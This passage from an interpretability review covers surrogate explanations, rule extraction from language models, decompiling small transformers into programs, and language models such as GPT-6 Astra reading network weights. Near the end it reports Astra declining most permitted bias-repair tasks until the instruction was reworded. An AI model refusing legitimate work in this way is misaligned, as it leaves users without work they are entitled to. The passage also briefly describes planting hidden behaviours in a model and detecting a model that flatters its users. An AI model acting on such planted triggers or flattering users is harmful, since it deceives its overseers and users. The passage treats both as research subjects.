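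Rudin also argues that a surrogate can match a model's outputs while using different factors. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores, with race as one of the inputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin thinks COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. Because of that correlation, a surrogate could use race in place of those factors and still reproduce many of the scores. She therefore suggests calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

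Making the network unnecessary is an advantage if the aim is to replace it, as it was for Bastani and colleagues, but they still needed the network to find the tree. On cart-pole, VIPER's tree scored 200 out of 200, while a tree learned without copying a trained network scored 104 after 200,000 practice runs. TREPAN's trees also outperformed those that C4.5 grew directly from the data. A lender who wants an interpretable model may therefore get a better one by training a network, fitting a tree to it, and then discarding the network.

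If the lender keeps using the network, it can at least show where the surrogate is reliable. *ReasonX* (2026) reports fidelity separately for each leaf of a surrogate tree, so an applicant might learn that the tree agrees with the network on 99 per cent of cases like hers, or on only 60 per cent. This largely answers Rudin's point about trust, provided that the lender measured fidelity on realistic cases. It does not help with the COMPAS problem, because the tree may still test the wrong factor even where its fidelity is perfect.

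*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) accepts that surrogates contain falsehoods but compares them to idealised models in science, which can provide understanding without being strictly true. It adds that interpretable models also simplify the world. The comparison is convincing for researchers, who can test where a simplification fails, but much less so for a refused applicant. An interpretable model that simplifies too much may lead the lender to a bad decision, whereas a surrogate that does so gives the applicant a false account of how the lender decided. Even *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) acknowledges a study in which explanation methods gave reassuring accounts of untrained models.

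### Rules from language models

Rudin's alternative is harder to apply to text because text does not come as a table of features such as income and debt. Researchers have therefore recently tried to extract rules from language models that already classify text well. In *J-Miner*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied small language models that they had trained further on tasks such as detecting spam. Their method is eclectic. It translates a model's activations into words from the model's vocabulary, selects the 16 words whose presence best separates the model's two possible outputs, and gives each word a positive or negative weight. The rule adds the weights of the words present and compares the total with a threshold.

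The table shows how often three sets of rules agreed with the classifier on new texts. One set uses only words that appear in the text. The "standalone" version uses J-Miner's rule, but a much smaller network reads the text and predicts which of the 16 words would be present in the classifier's activations.

| Task | Words in the text | J-Miner | J-Miner, standalone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 92.3% | 98.3% | 97.3% |
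| Formality | 78.7% | 95.3% | 92.3% |
| Toxicity | 61.0% | 90.5% | 89.0% |
| Film reviews | 69.8% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Sentiment | 62.3% | 84.3% | 90.2% |
| Sarcasm | 66.3% | 75.0% | 84.8% |
| Average | 71.7% | 88.8% | 91.1% |

The average is close to the best recent results on simpler networks. For example, *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) reports a fidelity of 90.7 per cent with 77 rules for a graph network that sorts scientific papers by topic, while an earlier method reached 78.6 per cent with 318 rules.

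J-Miner's rules are harder to interpret than they look. On average, a word that came up in the activations also appeared in the text only about 10 per cent of the time. In "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", the activations at "soooo" produced the word "amazing", which counted towards a positive classification. The rules also match the classifier's answers much less often when the classifier is wrong. On 281 texts it misclassified, they matched only 66 per cent of the time.

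The standalone version makes the rules portable, but it needs another network to do so. Its results also show that fidelity can rise while faithfulness falls. The small network predicted all 16 words correctly for only 18 per cent of texts, yet its answers matched the classifier's more often than those the rules gave using the classifier's real activations. Its errors tended to push the score towards the classifier's verdict. When Gao and colleagues also trained it to match the classifier's outputs, average fidelity rose to 93.3 per cent, but its word predictions got worse overall.

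*Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) extracts rules from two language models that judge whether text is harmful. A separate language model generates reasons for and against each verdict, and the method discards any reason not supported by the words that most influenced the judge. It then merges similar reasons into general rules, such as judging a request harmful because it asks for a weapon, even though the request is set in a video game.

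Fidelity ranged from 57 to 98 per cent across seven sets of prompts. Some of the highest figures came from HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, which consist of harmful requests, so labelling every request harmful would probably score almost as high. On XSTest, which mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous, fidelity was 74 per cent for one judge and 60 per cent for the other.

Gajcin et al. also tested whether the XSTest rules helped people predict a judge's verdicts. Eighteen colleagues each made predictions for ten prompts. Those who had seen the new rules were right 60 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for those who had seen rules from an older, word-based method, and the difference was not significant. No group worked without rules, so the study cannot show whether either set helped. Even someone who applied the new rules perfectly could expect to match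 the judge on at most about three-quarters of the prompts.

Language models can also write surrogates for other models. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model queried 32 medical risk models and wrote a formula to approximate each one. On average, its formulas explained 97.6 per cent of the variation in the models' outputs, compared with 95.9 per cent for an analyst's formulas. The fit was worst for neural networks. The language model's formulas were more accurate than the analyst's but harder to read, because they typically had 128 terms rather than 42.

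*From Prompts to Trees* (2026) builds readable decision trees from rules that a language model generates using its background knowledge. Such a tree may classify well, but it doesn't record how the model itself would decide a case.

A stricter test than fidelity is to plant a rule in a model and check whether an extraction method finds it. *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?* (2025) does this by instructing a language model to write in a convoluted way about topics with certain interdisciplinarity scores. It then compares the topics that the extracted rules pick out with those that trigger the planted rule. Because the researchers know the planted rule, they can more easily catch a surrogate that uses a merely correlated factor, as ProPublica's may have done.

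Developers can also let rules take over only some of a model's decisions. In *Teaching a Tree to Recover* (2026), a decision tree gradually learns from a language model that supervises another system. The tree uses a rule only after the language model has confirmed it in more than one episode, and sends every other case back to the language model. People can print and check the tree, but it cannot explain the cases that stay with the language model because the model keeps contradicting the rules.

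## Recovering the algorithm inside small trained networks

To find a network's own steps instead of fitting a surrogate to its outputs, researchers have to work out a candidate procedure from the weights and activations, then alter the network to check that its outputs depend on the parts the procedure uses. They have done this mostly for small networks trained on one precisely defined task.

### Addition on a clock face

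The best-known case is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 o'clock plus 7 hours is 4 o'clock. Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained one-layer transformers on this task. For one network, the clock had 113 numbers, from 0 to 112. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), 55 + 71 gives 13, because 126 − 113 = 13. The network was trained only on examples like this one and was not given the rule.

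The procedure that Nanda and colleagues found inside the network uses trigonometry. On a 12-hour clock, where each hour takes up 30 degrees, it would add 9 and 7 as follows. The network turns 9 into an angle of 270 degrees and 7 into 210 degrees. It represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which are 0 and −1 for the 9, and −0.87 and −0.5 for the 7. It then combines them using two standard identities:

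cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

The results are −0.5 and 0.87, the cosine and sine of 120 degrees, which is the angle for 4 o'clock. The network doesn't need to subtract 12, because 480 degrees and 120 degrees are the same point on the circle. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes this as composing two rotations.

Finally, the network gives every possible answer C the score cos(A + B − C). The correct answer, 4, scores 1, its neighbours 3 and 5 score 0.87, and 10, on the opposite side, scores −1. With 113 numbers on the circle, the neighbours would score 0.998, which is too close to 1 to separate the answers reliably. The network therefore repeats the calculation at several *frequencies*, using circles where each step covers a larger angle. If each hour on a second clock takes up 150 degrees, 3 and 5 score −0.87.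 Adding the two clocks' scores gives a total of 2 for the correct answer and 1 for the highest-scoring wrong answers, so the correct answer's lead grows from 0.13 to 1.

To check that the network worked this way, Nanda and colleagues removed frequencies from its computation and measured its error. They kept only the key frequencies to test whether the trigonometric procedure was enough by itself, and removed the key frequencies to test whether the network could do without them.

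They tracked both measures during training. The network soon got every training example right but did badly on new ones, because it had memorised the answers. Much later, its accuracy on new examples rose abruptly, a pattern known as *grokking*. Both measures had been changing steadily before that, so the general procedure was forming while accuracy on new examples was still low. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to interference from the memorised answers, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how the network sheds the memorising parts once the general procedure is complete.

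Not every network that adds correctly uses this procedure. According to *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), Zhong and colleagues (2023) found that transformers learn either this one, which they named the Clock, or another, which they named the Pizza. The Pizza uses the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. The midpoint of 9 and 7 lies towards 8, and the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies towards 2, directly opposite. Both pairs add up to 4, and the midpoint of every pair that does so lies on the line from 2 to 8, so the line identifies the answer. The method is weak for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, such as 11 and 5. Their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every such line, so the network has to rely on other frequencies.

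A description of a Pizza network as a Clock could have 100 per cent fidelity and still be wrong about how the network adds. This error hardly matters to a recipient who only needs a program that adds, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to know which pairs are difficult for the network or what will happen if they edit its weights. How different the Clock and the Pizza are also depends on how much detail a description keeps, and *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues for a single abstract algorithm.

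### From a recurrent network to Python

Nanda and colleagues worked out their network's algorithm by hand. In *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), Michaud, Liao and colleagues automated this work for small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep a few activations as memory. Their method, MIPS, follows fixed steps and decompiles the network without a language model.

Suppose a network reads a string of 0s and 1s and reports whether the number of 1s so far is odd. Its memory might hold a value near −1.7 after an even number of 1s and near 2.3 after an odd number. MIPS first uses an *integer autoencoder*, which finds whole numbers that can stand in for the values in memory, here 0 and 1. It then records how the memory changes with each input:

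| Memory | Input | New memory |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Symbolic regression finds a short formula for this table, such as "the new memory is 1 if the memory and the input differ". MIPS does the same for the output and writes both formulas as a Python program. The program can process strings of any length without the original network.

MIPS solved 32 of the 62 tasks in its benchmark. It depends on reducing the network's memory to whole numbers. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) points out that this rules out tasks with continuous quantities, such as the height of a falling object. The paper also notes that transformers are harder to read because they often store several features in overlapping sets of activations.

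### A programming language shaped like a transformer

A program extracted from a transformer will be shorter if the programming language has instructions for the operations transformers perform. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed such a language, RASP, in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021). A compiler called Tracr can turn RASP programs into transformer weights. *Decompiling Tracr Transformers*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes using Tracr to generate many pairs of programs and networks for training a decompiler. But Tracr builds each network to mirror its program, while an ordinarily trained network may not resemble any program.

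*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) extracted programs from transformers trained in the ordinary way. The paper's version of RASP, called D-RASP, has four main operations and starts with two variables: the item at each position (the *token*) and the position itself.

| Operation | What it does | Part of the transformer |
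|---|---|---|
| select | scores how relevant each earlier position is to the current one | attention scores |
| aggregate | turns the scores into shares and averages a variable accordingly | attention output |
| element-wise operation | applies a function at each position separately | the layers of units between attention steps |
| project | turns a variable into scores for the possible outputs | output weights |

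Huang and colleagues prove that a transformer of the same type as GPT-2, an older language model, can be translated exactly into D-RASP. Such a transformer keeps a running total of activations at each position, and each part of the network takes that total as input and adds its output to it. The translation separates these contributions, much as (t + p)(t + p) expands to tt + tp + pt + pp, and gives each one its own variable.

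The proof assumes that a transformer would give the same outputs if it rescaled its activations by a fixed amount. The actual rescaling, called *layer normalisation*, depends on the input and cannot be multiplied out, so the translation is exact only if this assumption holds.

As with the decision trees for ReLU networks, the exact translation can be very large. Huang and colleagues trained one network to find the most frequent letter in a string, and its translation takes 56 lines. The network has one layer with four *attention heads*, each of which computes its own attention shares. Each head needs four selects, one for each way of pairing the two starting variables, and two aggregates, so the four heads take 24 lines. The aggregates produce eight new variables, which makes ten with the starting two. Ten more lines each apply a function to one of these variables, producing another ten,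 and 20 lines turn all 20 variables into output scores. Two closing lines complete the program.

Each additional layer multiplies the number of variables by ten, and the number of selects grows with the square of the number of variables. The translation of a four-layer network for the same task has 16,201,616 lines, of which about 16 million are selects in the last layer.

### Cutting 16 million lines to three

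Most of these lines make no difference to the output. To find the ones that do, Huang and colleagues attach an adjustable gate to each connection in the network. A closed gate replaces the connection's value with a constant, so it carries no information about the input. Training then closes as many gates as possible while keeping the outputs close to the original network's. The process starts with whole components and splits only the remaining ones into individual paths, which avoids writing out all 16 million lines.

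The method then tries to replace the remaining tables of weights with simple operations from a library, such as "choose the position whose token equals the current one". If no operation fits, a person has to work out what the line does from its inputs and outputs.

Huang and colleagues count a decompilation as successful if the shortened program has a *match accuracy* of at least 90 per cent. This is a strict measure of fidelity, because an input counts as a match only if the program agrees with the network on the entire output. If the task is to copy 50 numbers, all 50 must agree. The researchers say they chose the threshold by common sense, and it allows a program to differ from its network on up to one input in ten.

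For the most frequent letter, both networks shrank to three lines. Leaving out the treatment of the markers that separate question and answer, the program is:

```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits1 = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

The first line has no selects, so every position is weighted equally and the average is each letter's share of the string. For "banana" these shares are one half for a, one third for n and one sixth for b. The second line uses these shares as scores, and the third turns the scores into probabilities, so the program outputs "a". After the simplifications, the program matched the one-layer network on 99 per cent of inputs and the four-layer network on nearly all of them.

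Other programs are almost as short. One network copies a list of numbers without repeats, such as 14, 23, 6, 9. At each position, its program records the number just before it. After writing 23, the program finds the position in the list that follows 23 and writes the number there, 6. Another network checks brackets nested at most four deep. Its program uses only the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the marker at the start of the string. Because the marker occurs exactly once, its share serves as a unit. The program allows another opening bracket only while the share of opening brackets minus the share of closing brackets is less than four times the marker's share.

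There is better evidence that these programs capture the network's own procedure than there is for a surrogate, because most lines correspond to identifiable parts of the network and the researchers tested those parts by intervening on them. However, the method searches for a set of parts that is *sufficient* for the behaviour, so it may remove a part that did the same job as one it kept. It also refits some of the functions it simplifies, so those lines imitate the original parts.

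Making a program more readable can make it less accurate. For a network that finds the majority in three interleaved strings of 0s and 1s, the program matched the network's output on 92 per cent of inputs after pruning, but on 80 per cent after library operations replaced its tables. On average, though, match accuracy stayed at about 95 per cent.

### Networks that generalise are easier to read

Huang and colleagues trained their networks on inputs of up to 50 items and tested them on inputs of up to 150. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2024) had conjectured that transformers work on inputs longer than those they were trained on when a short RASP program exists for the task. If that is because the network has learned such a program, it should be possible to decompile a network that works on longer inputs.

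On eight of eleven algorithmic tasks, at least some networks handled the longer inputs, and the method could decompile those networks. It could not decompile the networks that failed on longer inputs, including all the networks for the other three tasks: binary addition, checking whether the number of 1s is even, and copying strings with repeats.

The pattern was weaker for *formal languages*, which are sets of strings that follow an exact rule, such as having balanced brackets. Networks for 14 of the 17 languages generalised to longer strings, but the method could decompile only nine of them. It also failed on the three networks that did not generalise. The five that generalised but could not be decompiled needed their layer normalisation to vary with the input. One of these five checked brackets nested up to three deep. The method worked for depths of two, four and twelve, so this failure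 was probably due to the particular network rather than the task.

For each task, the researchers kept the network that generalised best. They also trained ten networks per algorithmic task, with the same design but different random starting weights, to see how much depended on chance.

| Task | Handled longer inputs | Decompiled | Different programs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter | 10 | 10 | 1 |
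| Majority of 0s and 1s | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Three interleaved majorities | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Counting from one number to another | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Copying, no repeated pairs | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Copying, no repeated numbers | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Copying in reverse, no repeated numbers | 8 | 9 | 4 |

The link between generalising and being readable is therefore strong, but there are exceptions in both directions. The table also shows an advantage of programs over wiring diagrams. After pruning, the ten networks trained to find the most frequent letter had seven different patterns of connections, but they all gave the same program, because a program does not record which head or layer performs each step.

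The link has a plausible explanation. A network can get short strings right with a patchwork of special cases, but these need not work on longer strings. A rule that treats every position alike works at any length and is also short to write down. Modular addition fits this explanation too, since the readable procedure allowed the network to add pairs of numbers it had not seen.

Huang and colleagues treat their failures to decompile networks that did not generalise as a finding about transformers, not a fault of the method. That is reasonable, but a failed decompilation alone cannot show that a network contains no short program. They accept that the method can miss one, for example when layer normalisation interferes. They also took six networks that were nearly perfect on short inputs but failed on long ones, and looked for programs that matched the networks' behaviour on short inputs only.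 This made it possible to decompile three of them. The other three still could not be decompiled, so their erratic behaviour on long inputs was not what made them hard to decompile.

### Building a network so that it can be read

A developer can train a transformer that is easy to convert into a program, instead of decompiling an ordinary one. Friedman, Wettig and Chen trained such transformers in *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023), and Zhang and colleagues extended the idea to numerical calculations with their *Discrete Transformer*.

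The Discrete Transformer keeps a list of separate numbers instead of a running total, so the results of different parts never mix. Each attention head copies one number from one position, and each small arithmetic unit usually takes only two numbers as input. Early in training, each head and unit uses a weighted mixture of many options, which training gradually narrows to only its chosen numbers.

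The extraction method then tests whether each head always looks the same number of steps back, or picks the largest or smallest value among recent ones. It uses symbolic regression to find a formula for each arithmetic unit, and works backwards from the output to assemble a Python program. For one task, the network had to output 1 if exactly one of the last two bits was 1. The extracted code was full of constants such as 3.57 and −0.61, but it simplified to

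y = a + b − 2ab,

where a and b are the two bits. This is exactly right for all four combinations.

Zhang and colleagues compared the Discrete Transformer's programs with those from MIPS on 24 tasks with whole-number answers. MIPS produced perfect programs for 21 tasks and the Discrete Transformer for 20. The Discrete Transformer's worst program, for motion in a magnetic field, was right only 2 per cent of the time. The Discrete Transformer also produced accurate programs for five tasks with continuous quantities, which MIPS could not attempt. The comparison leaves out tasks whose rules cannot be written with the symbolic regression program's usual operators, so it favours networks that a formula can describe.

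Researchers can also steer which procedure the network learns. For a simulated spring, the network normally calculated each position from the previous two. When Zhang and colleagues hid those two positions, it learned an equivalent formula that uses the position three steps back. The Clock and the Pizza are also two procedures for the same behaviour, but with the spring, the researchers could choose which one the network learned.

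The constraints that make the Discrete Transformer readable also limit what it can compute. The three-line program for the most frequent letter averages over the whole string in one step. A head that copies one value at a time cannot do this, so Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such tasks may need more layers as the input gets longer. They restored ordinary attention for a task that required averages. A small network also failed on a task that combines three bits because each arithmetic unit could take only two inputs, and allowing three fixed the problem.

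Their main experiments used sequences of ten items and networks with one or two layers, so they do not show how much the restrictions would reduce accuracy on ordinary text or loan applications. The approach also cannot explain a network already in use. A lender would have to train a new one, as Rudin recommends, and it might predict repayment less accurately than the old one.

### Parts of a language model

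Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple RASP program, because its training text is so varied and includes grammar and facts about the world. This seems right, since a short program can sort any list, but a program that gives the capital of every country has to store the capitals. Much of the length of a program that reproduced a language model would therefore come from stored facts rather than reasoning steps.

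They think it more plausible that a language model contains short programs for particular tasks. The main evidence is that researchers have found *induction heads* in real language models. These attention heads look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it, which is essentially the program Huang and colleagues extracted from the list-copying network. In a language model, the same steps could help complete a name that appeared earlier in a document.

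Nobody has yet shown that D-RASP decompilation works on part of a language model. Most current language models encode positions differently from the GPT-2-style networks that the method handles. Layer normalisation may be less of an obstacle, since Baroni and colleagues (2025) found that further training can make language models work with fixed rescaling with little loss of performance. A researcher would also have to find the inputs for which the model uses that part, and show that the rest of the model does not change the result. Any input can test a program extracted from a network trained only to find the most frequent letter, but the same few lines might explain only one step of a language model's answer.

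## Language models that read another network's weights

The decompilations described so far depended either on researchers who knew what to look for or on a method built for one type of network. On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and three colleagues at MIT reported that a general-purpose language model could do some of this work. Their blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, describes eight experiments with GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI had released two months earlier. Astra identified the purpose of small networks, repaired faulty ones, and wrote new ones without training them.

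In the simplest experiments, Astra received a network's weights as text, one row for each input, and a question in ordinary language. In others, it could also write Python code or run the network a limited number of times. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) lists the results.

| Task | What Astra could use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Name the games that four networks play | Weights only | 4 of 4 |
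| Name the shapes that three image generators draw | Weights only | 3 of 3 |
| Name the training language of three small language models | Middle layers only, with Python | Right in 6 of 6 attempts |
| Tell which of two language models flatters its users | Weights, then also attention patterns | 0 of 4 attempts, then right for all three pairs |
| Repair a network that stalls a simulated car | Weights only | Success in all 1,024 trials |
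| Write networks that play three video games | The games' rules and source code | 517 points at Breakout |
| Write a network that plays Go | Python and up to 50 batches of test runs | Beat a trained network of equal size |
| Repair a language model that does badly at maths | Python and a limited number of test runs | Test score rose from 7.9% to 48.1% |

Matthew Honnibal, a critic of the post, objected that its phrase "natively reading weights" covers very different set-ups. By his count, only three experiments worked from raw weights alone, and every experiment on a language model used Python. Goworek and colleagues repeat this count.

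The maths result is also less impressive than it looks, because the repaired model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, had tended to repeat the same reasoning until it ran out of room. According to *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026), a Russian news report, 93 per cent of its answers hit the length limit before the repair and 33 per cent did afterwards. Astra traced the repetition to a pattern in two layers and removed it by changing 0.016 per cent of the weights. The same approach did not significantly improve Gemma 3 270M, a small model that rarely got stuck, because its ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra had no single local cause.

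Kundu repeated the repair with Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, and raised Qwen's score from 6.7 per cent to between 51 and 58 per cent. Claude made Qwen's choice of words more random and adjusted the scores for "Wait" and for the marker that ends the reasoning, but did not change the two layers that Astra had edited. The extra randomness accounted for about a third of the gain. Two different edits therefore fixed the same fault, so a successful repair is only weak evidence that the repairer has found the cause.

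Neel Nanda, whose team worked out the modular addition network, thinks the post mainly shows that Astra is surprisingly good at old-fashioned interpretability research. Astra's method for finding the attention heads that copy earlier text supports his view. Astra multiplied tables of weights together, a published technique that the MIT researchers had not mentioned to it. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford, told Hindustan Times that Astra probably gained this ability only because its training included similar earlier experiments by people.

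### Reading a written network back into code

Goworek and colleagues, at the Alan Turing Institute in Britain, spent three days repeating and extending the experiments. Their most striking result was in Breakout, a game in which the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play and knock out bricks. The board is a 10 × 10 grid, and the network's 600 inputs record which of six kinds of object is in each cell. Astra wrote all 20,486 of the network's weights in a single reply.

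Goworek and colleagues then asked Claude Opus 5.5 and a separate session of Astra to translate the network into Python. Both had the weights, the rules and the game's source code. They could analyse the weights with Python but had instructions not to run the network or simulate the game. Each finished within about six minutes. Both programs matched the network in every game state tested, and both scored exactly the same average as the network over 1,000 games. In outline, they do this:

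```
target = column where the ball will land, allowing for bounces
move the paddle towards target
```

Two of the network's units track which way the ball is moving, four predict where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle. Nothing in the network responds to the bricks. This decompilation agrees with the design notes Astra gave when it wrote the network, so here the researchers could check it against a known plan as well as the outputs. Both models also produced matching programs when the researchers told them nothing about the game.

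The network was easy to translate because it already worked much like a program. Only 815 of its weights are nonzero, and it uses only six of the 32 units in its first layer. Many of its weights are also huge, which makes units act like switches. For example, a tanh unit squeezes its input into the range from −1 to 1. With a weight of 0.5, inputs of 0.2 and 1 produce outputs of about 0.10 and 0.46, so the output depends on the exact size of the input. With a weight of 500, both inputs produce an output of 1, and the output depends only on whether the input is positive. Anyone reading the weights can replace such a unit with an "if" statement.

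| | Written by Astra | Trained on the game |
|---|---|---|
| Weights that are not zero | 4% | nearly all |
| Typical size of those weights | 10 | 0.08 |
| Largest weight | 1,000 | below 9 |

The method also works on networks that play badly. The same two models decompiled three weaker networks written by other language models, including one that scored a single point, and the resulting programs reproduced the networks' mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model that cannot write a strong Breakout network, also decompiled Astra's network perfectly.

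A language model that writes a weak network may not know how to play the game, or it may know a good strategy but be unable to turn it into weights. To tell the two apart, Goworek and colleagues asked several models to write a Breakout strategy both as a Python program and as a network.

| Model | Release | Score as a program | Score as a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 | 3 |
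| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 580 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 626 | 112 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 696 | 457 |

The figure for Opus 5.5's networks is low partly because two of its three attempts ran out of space before it wrote any weights and were counted as zero. Even so, models could write a good program before they could write a good network, and the program always scored higher. Putting the strategy into weights first therefore only loses information for someone who wants a portable version of it.

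Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for networks for two new versions of Breakout, one mirrored and one upside down. The networks it wrote averaged 515, while its network for the standard game scored almost nothing on the new versions, so Astra was not reproducing a network from its training data. The comparison with training deserves less weight, because the MIT post's trained network scored 25, whereas another group has reported 679 for a well-tuned network trained with the same algorithm, although that group may have scored the game differently.

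### What Astra missed in trained networks

Most networks that anyone would want to explain are trained, and Astra read these much less well. In the original experiment, the first layer of each network reveals a lot because every input stands for a known kind of object in a known cell. If an object never appears in a cell during training, the weights leading out of that input barely change, so the larger weights map where objects appear. Sean Goedecke, another critic, showed that a few lines of code turn these weights into a picture in which a person can spot Breakout's paddle or the maze in Pac-Man.

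Goworek and colleagues tested whether Astra could read more than this map. They trained networks on three games outside the original experiment and asked Astra about each one three times, without tools.

| Game | What Astra recovered | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Whac-A-Mole, where the player stands on a mole and hits it by choosing to do nothing | The nine holes, some of them dangerous, and the game's name | That doing nothing hits the mole |
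| A falling asteroid that must dodge a spaceship's bullets and hit the ship | The goal on the bottom row and the moving hazards | That the ship fires the hazards |
| A shooter on the middle row, where "up" and "down" fire at targets | The layout, and in one run the shooting | That a missed shot comes back round the other side of the screen |

Astra read the layouts from the weights rather than guessing them. An earlier Whac-A-Mole network, trained for a hundredth as long, used only six of the nine holes, and Astra named exactly those six. Its one success with the mechanics was inferring that "up" and "down" must do something other than move, because the shooter never leaves its row even though those actions have strong weights.

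Some of the game mechanics missing from Astra's descriptions may not be in the weights. A network can learn to dodge a bullet without representing what fired it, just as a lender's network can count a recent move against an applicant without representing why people who move miss payments. Astra may therefore have read the network accurately when it did not name the ship as the source. That explanation does not work for Whac-A-Mole, because a network that plays well has to choose "do nothing" when it stands on a mole. That rule is part of the network's decision procedure, but Astra described "do nothing" as an action the player avoids.

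The contrast between written and trained networks is probably real, but these two tests make it look larger than it is. The models that decompiled the Breakout network could use Python, while Astra had to read the trained networks unaided. Goworek and colleagues do not report trying to decompile a trained Breakout network with the same tools. That would require explaining nearly 20,000 small weights, or showing that most of them make no difference, as Huang and colleagues did by pruning.

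Language models were able to read one trained network. Oksanen (2026), in *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller*, gave Astra and Claude Fable, another Anthropic model, a network of 253 weights trained to steer a tractor. The models worked out how it responds to steering errors, and the rules they stated matched measurements of the network. It helped considerably that the network was tiny and that the prompt supplied the tractor's equations and the meaning of every input. Still, the result shows that training alone does not make a network unreadable.

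Repairs are also a poor test of whether a model can read weights, because a model that knows a textbook control method can install it without understanding the network it is repairing. One model adapted the tractor network to a slower steering mechanism by editing the trained weights, and the other replaced them with its own controller. Oksanen cites a study by Lehmann in which Astra likewise rebuilt the strategies of trained game players, while Claude Opus 5.5 made small edits. In Kundu's replication, Claude's edits made a network that had never got a car up a hill succeed in every trial, but every repaired or newly written controller followed a known textbook method.

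### Falling back on familiar answers

When language models can't determine something from the weights, they tend to guess something well known. Astra called the asteroid game Frogger in all three runs, even though it described the game almost exactly. When Kundu gave Claude the middle layers of three small language models, Claude correctly found, in all 15 runs, the copying head that measurements had identified. It also named English as the training language in all 15, although one model had learned from Python code and another from Japanese in Roman letters.

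*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* describes a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 found structure in a network's weights but misidentified the classes. The author trained image classifiers with about 125,000 weights and asked Claude to work out, without tools, what they did. One classifier had learned CIFAR-10, a public set of small photographs with four classes of vehicle and six of animal. Claude recognised the set and saw that the output weights fell into two groups. When the author moved the vehicles to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7, Claude still grouped those four outputs correctly, but it named them in CIFAR-10's usual order, so it labelled the aeroplane output "bird". All its interpretations of class pairs were wrong.

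Claude read the structure from the weights but took the meanings from memory. Given a network that classified satellite images almost perfectly, it described the images as photographs of animals and labelled one output "frog", although a feature that favours that output responds most strongly to trees. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* also reports that Claude's local arithmetic was accurate. For example, Claude worked out from a few stored averages that one network had stopped training after about three steps.

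Shuffling the weights is a useful check on such guesses. Astra and Opus 5.5 named the original four games every time in the Turing Institute's runs, but did no better than chance after the researchers shuffled the weights. Willison (2026) reported that Qwen 3.8 27B, which is small enough to run on his laptop, could also interpret weights. Goworek and colleagues found it much less reliable. It got some information from the weights, but not much, naming the right game in 50 of 132 attempts, compared with 17 of 116 on shuffled weights.

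### Larger networks and a calculator

Language models also get worse at reading weights without tools as the networks grow. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, trained networks to predict the risk of death for simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. They planted a relationship in the data, such as a risk that rises only when two laboratory values are both high, and asked Astra to write a surrogate for each network. They counted the relationship as recovered if the surrogate gave it the right direction and at least half the strength it had in the network.

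| Weights in the network | Recovered without tools | Recovered with a calculator |
|---|---|---|
| 353 | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
| 1,217 | 5 of 6 | not tested |
| 3,457 | 4 of 6 | 12 of 12 |
| 38,401 | not tested | 12 of 12 |

On the smallest networks, Astra was reading the function the weights compute. Liu and Yang reordered the intermediate units in two 105-weight networks and reversed the signs of half of those units, which changed every weight but none of the outputs. Astra still found the same relationships at almost the same strengths. At 3,457 weights, it often could not finish the arithmetic. It then calculated how the risk changes around one average patient and applied those slopes to everyone. Fixed slopes cannot express a risk that rises only when two values are both high, so Astra recovered that relationship in only one run of three.

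With a calculator, Astra recovered every planted relationship, and at the two largest sizes in the table its surrogates explained 92 to 98 per cent of the variation in the networks' outputs. But it did just as well when it had no access to the weights and the calculator returned only the network's predictions. Used this way, Astra is a pedagogical method like TREPAN, and its surrogates do not record the network's own steps.

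The wording of the instruction also affects whether a model attempts the task. Given a one-sentence instruction to answer the user's request, Astra declined 17 of 21 tasks that involved finding or repairing a bias in a network, often because the question left some choice open. When Liu and Yang told it to make a defensible choice and continue, it declined none of 24 tasks. Some reported failures of weight reading may therefore reflect the instruction more than the model's ability.

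### Digits and the limits of a short program

A short program can play Breakout well because the board consists of zeros and ones and a couple of rules are enough. Recognising handwriting has no obvious rules, so Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a network that identifies handwritten digits. Astra had no tools and no access to the images.

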